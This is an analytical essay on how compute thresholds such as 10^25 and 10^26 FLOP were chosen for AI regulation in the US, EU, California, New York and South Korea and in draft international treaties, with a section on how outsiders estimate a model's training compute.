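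On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. It required developers of the most powerful general models to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of tests in which people deliberately look for flaws. The Commerce Department was to define which models this covered. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second.

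A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

The order does not explain why it switched from names to numbers. One likely reason appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how to define the models that governments should regulate. Developers need to be able to tell before training whether a binding rule applies, and a compute threshold lets them do so. The paper also considers a rule that would cover any model more capable than those already shown to be safe. Developers and regulators could disagree about which model is more capable, though, because better data or a better algorithm can let a new model surpass an old one with less compute. A limit at GPT-4's training compute would avoid that dispute, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

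### What officials said about 10^26

In its account of a White House briefing on the order, CIO Dive quoted a senior administration official whose understanding was that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was aimed at the next generation. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported a similar explanation from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. According to Scharre, an official at a briefing he attended said that current models would fall below the threshold and the next generation of leading models would probably cross it.

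The general aim is documented, at least second-hand. There is no documentation that officials started from an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, or of why they preferred 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, which would also have been above every model on the market. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and compared it with GPT-4's rumoured 2 × 10^25 operations. Henshall made the same comparison using Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4 was the most capable public model at the time, so anyone who wanted a line above current models would have had to consider it. That officials started from GPT-4 is therefore a good inference, but nobody involved in the decision has confirmed it in these accounts.

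Another possible starting point is cost. *Frontier AI Regulation* offers 10^26 only as an example and notes that this much computing would cost nearly $100 million or more. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, calculated the cost by assuming H100 chips that perform 2,000 trillion operations per second, run at 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. The total for 10^25 was $10.4 million.

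In early 2024, 10^26 operations cost close to $100 million, which is also a power of ten. But the match depends on the chip. Clark's figure for the older A100 was $119 million before he allowed for any failures. The officials quoted at the time did not mention cost. *Frontier AI Regulation* first appeared in July 2023 and was revised after the order came out, so it cannot settle where the White House got its number.

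In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener gave a clearer reason for the same figure, 10^26, which he put into Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that exceeded this threshold and cost at least $100 million to build. According to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, Wiener wrote that the figure excluded models that testing had already shown could not cause critical harm. This again explains why the threshold was set above existing models, but not how far above.

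The order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, does not fit this explanation. Epoch AI later estimated that a Chinese protein model had already used about six times that many, so the threshold was apparently not chosen as the first power of ten above the largest existing model.

### Europe's lower number

EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, about six weeks after the American order. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that this covers GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time. An early question-and-answer page from the European Commission described the threshold as capturing the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Gemini. Neither description establishes why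 the negotiators chose that number.

If both governments had GPT-4 in mind, the Americans rounded up by a factor of five to leave it out, and the Europeans rounded down by a factor of two to include it. The rounding account predicts this. The earlier treaties left open how far negotiators would move a figure to reach a round one, and these two cases suggest an answer: people who count in exponents seem willing to move it much further than arms negotiators did. Such coarse rounding has small consequences when it affects a reporting duty. A state might object more strongly if the rounding decided whether its largest developer could train at all.

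The AI Act also attaches heavier duties to the lower threshold, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out. American developers training models above 10^26 would mostly have supplied information, while European rules require developers above 10^25 to evaluate their models and deal with the risks. Heim and Koessler would expect the stricter regime to start at the higher level. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had planned, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. He guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them.

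During the same weeks, Britain defined frontier AI without a compute figure. For the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, the term meant general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. The three governments were looking at the same few models and had access to much the same advice. Their disagreement shows that the technical situation of late 2023 made no single number obvious, though it wasn't a failure to coordinate, since the governments were not trying to match one another.

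### The numbers spread

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025. The proposal raised the networking speed used in defining a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds unchanged.

Other rules had already used powers of ten as thresholds. The Treasury Department's rule on foreign investment forbids Americans to make certain investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals that involve systems above 10^23. When the Treasury consulted the public in 2024, it offered 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as options for the main ban, with no values in between.

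In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced export controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some closed AI models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). The rule applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

U.S. states then adopted the federal figure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as building on California's framework. South Korea applies safety duties to systems that reach 10^26 and meet further criteria.

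| Rule | Compute figure | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data; 10^20 per second for clusters | Reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation and risk management | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Safety duties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
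| US investment rule | 10^25; 10^24 for biological data; 10^23 | Investment ban; notification at the lowest level | Took effect in January 2025; Congress has ordered new rules |
| US export rule on model weights | 10^26 | Export licence | Not enforced since May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publication of safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 | Risk management | In force since January 2026 |
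| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules caps training compute. The investment rule comes closest because it is a prohibition, but it only prohibits financing a developer. Chinese companies may still train models of any size.

The federal government has no public replacement for the 2023 reporting threshold. Trump's June 2026 order does not require companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the administration and the large AI companies have agreed on a framework that only the participants may read. If the framework contains a compute number, that number cannot become a focal point for talks with other states while it stays secret.

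### What copying does to a number

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that 10^26 "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". A drafter who copies an existing threshold does not have to defend a new one, and developers already know whether their models cross it. Each further law gives the next drafter another precedent to cite. Copying also brings the number closer to common knowledge, because officials in one country can assume that their counterparts have seen it in several places. This can happen even if nobody remembers why the first drafter chose the number.

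Much of the table may go back to one White House decision in 2023. New York's drafters had California's law to work from, and California's had the federal order. The laws that contain 10^26 should therefore not be counted as separate judgements that it is the right level.

In 2023, officials chose 10^26 because they wanted a threshold above every model on the market. That reason no longer applied by the time the number reached state law, since Grok-3 had passed 10^26 seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. California's legislators kept the figure anyway. If they had set a new threshold the same way, using Grok 4, the largest model of that summer, they would have rounded up to 10^27.

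This is modest evidence that 10^26 was chosen because it was a focal point, or at least a precedent, rather than by rounding the compute of a current model. The evidence is only modest because a law meant to cover today's leading developers needs a threshold below the training compute of their models, and 10^26 had become one by 2025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, describes 10^26 as above the frontier, 10^25 as at it and 10^24 as below it, but those labels were already becoming outdated that year.

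SB 1047 contained both a round threshold, 10^26 operations, and an unround one. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a large model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. After SB 1047 was vetoed, SB 53 kept 10^26 but dropped the second figure, counting fine-tuning towards the total instead. This is weak evidence that round thresholds last better, because it is a single case and the legislators were also simplifying the bill.

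Outside specialist circles, the number is familiar but not well understood. The Associated Press story gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a million times the speed of the clusters the order covered. CIO Dive made the same mistake, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star repeated the AP's version in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024). Writers who avoided the exponent called it "100 septillion", "100 trillion trillion" or "100 million billion billion". A voter who read all three might not realise they were the same number.

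The 10^26 threshold became a political symbol. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist who opposed the California bill, asked on a podcast what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of "ten to the 26th flops". Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, objected that there was no clear scientific support for using such thresholds to measure risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, replied that the measure was imperfect but the best available. They were all arguing about whether to have a compute threshold, and moving it to 2 × 10^26 would not have met any of the objections the AP reported.

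Drafters usually treat their numbers as temporary. The American order required the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, and the European Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation. In comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that any threshold will become obsolete and that quick updating should be central to its design. Such provisions make a number easier to accept, but they also give everyone reason to expect it to change, which weakens it as a focal point in negotiations.

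### Thresholds that are not powers of ten

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This threshold is relative, so it works much like a frontier-model limit applied to one model at a time. If the original model has systemic risk and the company does not know how much compute went into it, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

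California's discarded 3 × 10^25 was also close to a third of its main threshold. Both figures lie about midway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, though the drafters may simply have liked the number three. Both unround thresholds depend on a round one, and they give some support to the guess that negotiators who could not agree on 10^25 or 10^26 would choose 3 × 10^25.

Limits on chip exports follow a different pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the American controls on sales to China define restricted chips by their performance. The October 2022 version covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs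 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and it exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The rule's thresholds do not mention the A100, so the connection is inferred from how closely they match the chip on two separate measures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a similar chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Henshall's article that a training threshold could similarly lead developers to seek the same performance from slightly less compute.

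The January 2025 export rule also included a limit that looks arbitrary in its legal unit but round when counted in chips. It would have restricted many countries to chips with a combined score of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

These rules show that officials will tie a limit to a named product when they know its specifications. Nvidia publishes the speed of its chips, so the drafters could set a limit 4% below the A100's score and be confident about which chips it covered. They could not have done this with GPT-4, because its developer had not disclosed how much compute it took to train. If a developer disclosed that figure to both sides, a frontier-model limit would look more like the chip rules and less like 10^26.

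### Two neighbouring precedents

Precedent works best when it supports only one number. A negotiator who wants a higher cap can cite 10^26 from California, New York and South Korea, while one who wants a lower cap can cite 10^25 from the EU, which has a larger market than any of them. Neither has to accept that the other's number is more obvious. In Bolton and Karagözoğlu's study, participants in much the same position mostly settled somewhere in between.

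The European and American thresholds could still converge. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold by a whole power of ten, to 10^26, and review it regularly. If the Commission agreed, European and American negotiators would have the same number in their own laws, and 10^26 would be a much stronger candidate for a negotiated limit than it is now, at least among Western governments.

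*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says, based on discussions in policy circles, that China may be considering similar measures. China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, require filings from services that can influence public opinion and do not use training compute as a criterion. A group of Chinese scholars published a draft AI law in 2024 that would place extra duties on foundation models above "a certain level" of compute, size or use, but did not specify the level. One of China's many technical standards could still contain a compute figure.

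The 10^25 threshold in the investment rule is therefore the American number that affects Chinese developers most directly. Chinese companies seeking American investment have had to know whether their models exceed it. The Chinese government would presumably recognise the figure in a negotiation, but it might be reluctant to accept it as a cap because Washington first used it to restrict China's industry.

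## Limits proposed in draft international agreements

Researchers and campaigners have gone further than lawmakers and drafted international agreements that would ban training above a stated amount of compute. No governments have negotiated over these drafts, but they show which numbers people choose when they design a cap, and some drafters have explained their choice.

### Five proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement and list compute limits for four. Two are the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the "pause button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

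The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) set out a complete treaty with a compute cap as its main provision. The bibliography of *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists Akash Wasil as Miotti's co-author.

The table gives the limits in all five proposals. "Regulated" means developers need a licence, approval or special safeguards. The figures for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre are as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten.

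| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed forbidden above (FLOP/s) | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25, but only as an example | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP/s |
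| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Every figure given in FLOP is a power of ten, but the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, so the drafters evidently disagree about where the limit should be.

None of the five proposals sets its cap at 10^26, the most common threshold in domestic law. Their drafters seem not to have felt bound by a threshold that legislators had used for reporting. However, the two proposals with a cap of 10^27 would start licensing at 10^25, where the EU's duties begin. Drafters may reuse a threshold more readily when it serves roughly the same purpose as in existing law.

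The four speed limits in FLOP/s also correspond to round numbers of chips. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, just under 10^15, so the limits equal about 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster running without interruption at Aguirre's upper speed limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. At the upper limit in *A Narrow Path*, it would need more than three years, so a developer with a normal schedule would be constrained by the speed limit long before reaching the cap.

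### A cap that may not be one

The 10^25 in the table is doubtful. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and they describe it as an initial ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it. That is a reporting threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit above which training is forbidden. Koopmanschap helped write both papers and may know what his co-authors had in mind, though the passage does not recommend a ban at 10^25.

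Al Ramiah and colleagues say more about how to revise a threshold than about where to set it initially. They propose that a panel of experts meet regularly and use broad tests of model ability as a guide. If a new model matched the previous best with less compute, the panel would adjust the threshold.

Someone who read only the comparison would conclude that a group already advocated 10^25 as a treaty cap. A delegate looking for a compromise between 10^24 and 10^27 might then cite 10^25 as a serious middle position.

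### From 10^24 to 10^27

Miotti has proposed both the lowest cap and the highest. Shortly before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, he recommended a cap of 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), describing it as "around the size of ChatGPT". He thus used a well-known product as a guide to scale and wrote the limit as a power of ten, much as the rounding account would predict.

ChatGPT is an ambiguous measure, though, because OpenAI has replaced the model behind it several times. By late 2023 paying users could already choose GPT-4, which took about twenty times as much compute to train as the cap allowed, so a minister who heard that the limit was the size of ChatGPT might have assumed that GPT-4 complied. Stating the cap as a power of ten removed that ambiguity, and mentioning ChatGPT gave people unfamiliar with the exponents a rough idea of the cap's size.

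The treaty draft that followed kept 10^24 and added a lower threshold of 10^21, with no explanation for either value. Miotti called the thresholds imperfect proxies and expected the parties to lower them at yearly conferences in Geneva as algorithms improved.

The April 2025 version of *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the 10^24 in Miotti's text of eighteen months earlier. Growth in AI models does not explain the increase. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, or about 11-fold over the eighteen months, so keeping the cap in the same position relative to the frontier would have raised it only to about 10^25. If Miotti had chosen 10^24 for its own sake, he would have kept it.

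The cap also moved relative to existing models. In 2023 it was about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, so nobody could have repeated that run. In 2025 it was above the compute of every known model. Koopmanschap and Barten do not record the reason, but Miotti and his co-authors had probably changed their minds about whether the cap should push developers back or only stop them from going much further. If so, they chose the exponent to suit the cap's purpose and used an exact power of ten out of habit.

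### The case for 10^24

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group concerned with the risks of superintelligence. They justify their numbers in notes to the draft and at greater length in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

MIRI argues mainly for caution, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and prediction error, are not enough to determine that scale, since they assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

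The team also thought the best models of the time might be close to having some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. An AI able to do research would be a particular problem for the agreement, because it would make it harder for inspectors to enforce the restrictions on research that accompany the cap.

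The team lowered the limit further to account for algorithmic progress. They assumed the agreement would take effect one or two years later. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen, by about a factor of three a year according to the estimate they cite, and perhaps faster.

Scher and colleagues describe the cap of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

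The paper explains the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP more precisely. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the agreement would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to reach it and two years to reach 10^24. The paper adds that hobbyists would be unlikely to cross 10^22 by accident and that models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless.

### Monitoring favours a higher cap

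MIRI concedes that higher thresholds are generally easier to monitor in practice, though its team gave this consideration little weight. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP can be much easier to hide than one of 10^26. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and 100 would reach 10^24 in the same time. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably identify a data centre with about 10,000 H100s by its large cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits inside a twelve-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

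If inspectors had to rely on satellites, the lowest cap they could enforce against a developer willing to train for four months would be about 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is rough. It assumes that satellites can detect sites with about 10,000 chips or more, a figure that comes from a single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that tried to hide a site could conceal a larger one.

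Scher and colleagues would require parties to declare their larger clusters and have inspectors follow new chips from the factory, rather than rely on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to work even with a low cap. They think the search for chips that a state has already hidden would fail first.

### Which reasons pick the number

Caution is a reason to set a low cap, but it doesn't determine how low. Drafters can calculate a cap from the rate of algorithmic progress, but the result depends on which model they start from. Suppose they consider the scale of Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, acceptable today and allow for one or two years of progress at a factor of three a year. The cap should then be between about 6 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If they start from DeepSeek-V3, the same allowance gives a cap between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

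The choice of reference model matters far more than the rounding to a power of ten. Scher and colleagues could describe 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the training compute of a near-frontier model because DeepSeek had trained an unusually strong model with little compute. MIRI also describes the same cap as far below the compute used for today's frontier models. Both descriptions are fair because models of roughly comparable ability differed in training compute by a factor of 100 or more. A cap set slightly below Grok 4's training compute would have been 10^26 FLOP.

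Together, the stated reasons make a reasonable case for a cap well below the frontier and well above what hobbyists use. That leaves a range of perhaps two orders of magnitude, and none of the reasons favours 10^24 over 2 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^23. Using DeepSeek-V3 as a reference point narrows the range, and rounding down by a factor of three gives 10^24. The team call their numbers guesses and say they are not tied to them.

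Miotti had arrived at the same number, 10^24, two years earlier, but explained it using a different model, ChatGPT. The number may have become familiar to people who wanted a strict cap. The match could equally be chance, since drafters who want a power of ten below the frontier have only a few to choose from.

The two drafts count training compute differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Developers now do most of their training with numbers shorter than 32 bits, so a literal reading of Miotti's definition would leave much of a modern training run uncounted. Two delegations that agreed on 10^24 FLOP without agreeing on a definition could therefore have different limits in mind.

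A threshold based on a guess would also be hard to correct once in force. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council on which the United States and China each hold a veto. If either country vetoed the change, the original thresholds would return.

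### Why not start from what has already proved safe?

A government asked to accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP could object that developers have already trained models with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and no catastrophe has followed, so the cap should start there. The higher cap would let companies keep making models like those they already sell, and it would be based on experience instead of speculation. This objection has some force against MIRI's team in particular, because they agree that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns them.

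MIRI replies that the record of existing models applies only to the training methods used at the time. A later run with the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model, which nobody could test before it existed. MIRI therefore recommends keeping AI capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution, even though the dangerous level is probably above it.

This is a good answer to a cap set at exactly 5 × 10^26, but it is less convincing as a defence of 10^24, which is 500 times lower. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, making up that difference would take between five and six years, and the agreement would restrict the research that improves algorithms. Most of the margin therefore guards against faster progress, evasion and ignorance. How large it should be depends on how bad one thinks the outcome could be. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, and a government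 that did not share this fear could accept every step of their reasoning and still ask for 10^26.

The objection doesn't lead to a round number either. Someone who accepted it would propose "no larger than Grok 4", or round up to 10^27, the first power of ten above that model's training compute. Aguirre's cap and the one in *A Narrow Path* are both 10^27, although both texts predate Grok 4.

### Names, chips and speeds

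The best-known call for a limit on AI training, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, contained no compute figure. The Future of Life Institute published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

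The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" gathered tens of thousands of signatures. People could sign it without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used or deciding whether "powerful" referred to compute or ability, but an inspector would have needed to know both. Miotti's treaty draft, which appeared eight months later, defined its limit with a power of ten instead of a model name. A treaty needs a number to settle disputes, but a model name is enough for a public appeal, whose supporters will never measure anything. Negotiators could well use both, as Miotti did, with a model to explain the limit and a number to define it.

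The limit of 16 H100s is the clearest use of a named product in these drafts. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because few individuals own that many chips and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They mention 8 as a possible stricter limit. Both numbers probably reflect how manufacturers sell the hardware. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips, so the limit allows two servers but not a third. It equals about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is not a round number.

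The same draft in effect proposes a freeze, intended to keep AI abilities roughly where they are. Parties could keep using existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had already published many of these, so no treaty could withdraw them. MIRI notes that a freeze might appeal to people who worry about jobs but don't particularly fear superintelligence.

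Calls in 2026 to pace AI development suggest another kind of limit, on how fast developers may advance. Such a rule would need both a starting level and a growth rate, while a fixed cap needs only one number. For example, if states let the largest permitted training run double each year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach 10^27 after one year and 4 × 10^27 after three. "Double each year" is easy to remember, but negotiators would still have to agree on the starting level, and if they chose a power of ten, the limit would soon exceed it.

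Miotti also combines a total ban on human-level AI and superintelligence with a ban on all systems above 10^24. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, they add a presumption that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

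### A small circle of authors

These proposals were not developed independently. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their enforcement mechanisms from work at MIRI. Scher and colleagues cite Al Ramiah's team, Aguirre, and a 2023 paper that Miotti co-wrote. Koopmanschap and Barten based their comparison on how Scher's team had divided up the problem. Aguirre's institute published the 2023 letter. People who read one another's drafts tend to pick up the same notation, so their shared use of powers of ten is weak evidence that strangers would do the same.

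The draft agreements propose different limits, which suggests that no single power of ten stands out from the others. The drafts reflect similar fears and use the same units, and none of the drafters was bargaining on behalf of a state, so one would expect them to choose the same limit if one were obvious. However, they were not trying to match each other, and they might have converged if an agreement had depended on it.

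None of the five proposals comes from a government or a Chinese institution. The plans for Britain's G20 compact and the Chinese scholars' draft law of 2024 contain no compute figure. Scher and colleagues would give China a veto over every threshold and require its inspectors' approval for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Researchers at an American institute chose the thresholds that China would be asked to help enforce, partly by reference to a Chinese model.

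## Measurements of compute and the life of a fixed limit

A river works as a border partly because soldiers on both banks can see it, but nobody can see how much compute a training run has used. To know whether a run has reached a cap such as 10^26 FLOP, a government needs the developer's records or an outsider's estimate, and outsiders' estimates are often too rough to distinguish one power of ten from the next.

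### Estimating a training run

Epoch AI, whose figures most of the literature uses, has two main methods, which it sets out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilisation, the share of top speed that they reach in practice. The worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model of 2020. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At a utilisation of 30%, the total is

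2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI gave neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch AI had to assume both. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the hardware's top speed. At 50% utilisation, the estimate for ImageGPT would rise to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, above the 10^22 level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

The other method calculates the number of operations from the model's design. For most language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published both quantities, because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

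If a developer has published neither, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. On models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method also overstates the compute of newer models, which need less of it to reach the same scores, so Epoch AI declined to use it on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

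### The margins of error

Epoch AI labels its database entries "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% confidence. It has used 90% intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, size and data, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. The table applies these margins, and the factor of five from the test-score method, to a model with estimated training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same as Grok 4.

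| Margin of error | Range (FLOP) | Powers of ten within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 (Confident) | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Factor of 5 | 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^26 (just), 10^27 |
| Factor of 10 (Likely) | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27 | 10^26, 10^27 |
| Factor of 31 (Speculative) | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 |

Even with the narrowest margin of error, it is unclear whether this model would be legal under a cap of 10^27. The estimate for GPT-4 is even less certain. Epoch AI uses it to illustrate the "Speculative" label because it rests on second-hand reports. A factor of 31 in either direction from the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 gives a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes three of the four caps under discussion.

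### The models of 2026

No closed frontier model of 2026 appears to have a public estimate of its training compute with a stated method. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included none of them. It also lacked compute figures for several older closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, shows how little information outsiders have for estimating training compute. European law required a public account of its training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form, which has no upper bound. The summary gives no parameter count or compute figure, so outsiders cannot use the counting method to estimate the model's compute.

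The hardware method does slightly better. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. In the same article, Nvidia's chief executive seems to describe 100,000 server racks, each of which would hold 72 chips, but Brockman's version is far more plausible. Neither man said how long the run lasted, but Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic. A comment on *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions*, which tries to estimate the size of an Anthropic model from the price of its output, puts the speed of one of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers.

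100,000 such chips running at 30% to 50% utilisation for one to nine months would perform between 4 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI trained with 16-bit numbers, both figures would roughly halve. A negotiator could not tell from this range whether Astra was above 10^27, or even whether it used more compute than Grok 4.

The newest model need not be the largest one, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI trained its 2025 flagship, GPT-5, with less compute than its predecessor. Two delegations that agreed on "nothing bigger than OpenAI's current model" in late 2025 would probably have set a lower cap than if they had agreed on the same words six months earlier.

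### Which limits suffer most

A written cap such as 10^26 is exact, so only the size of each new run is uncertain. If the limit is set relative to a frontier model, the limit is uncertain too, because that model's compute must also be estimated. If the estimates for the reference model and the new run could each be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the comparison could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7.

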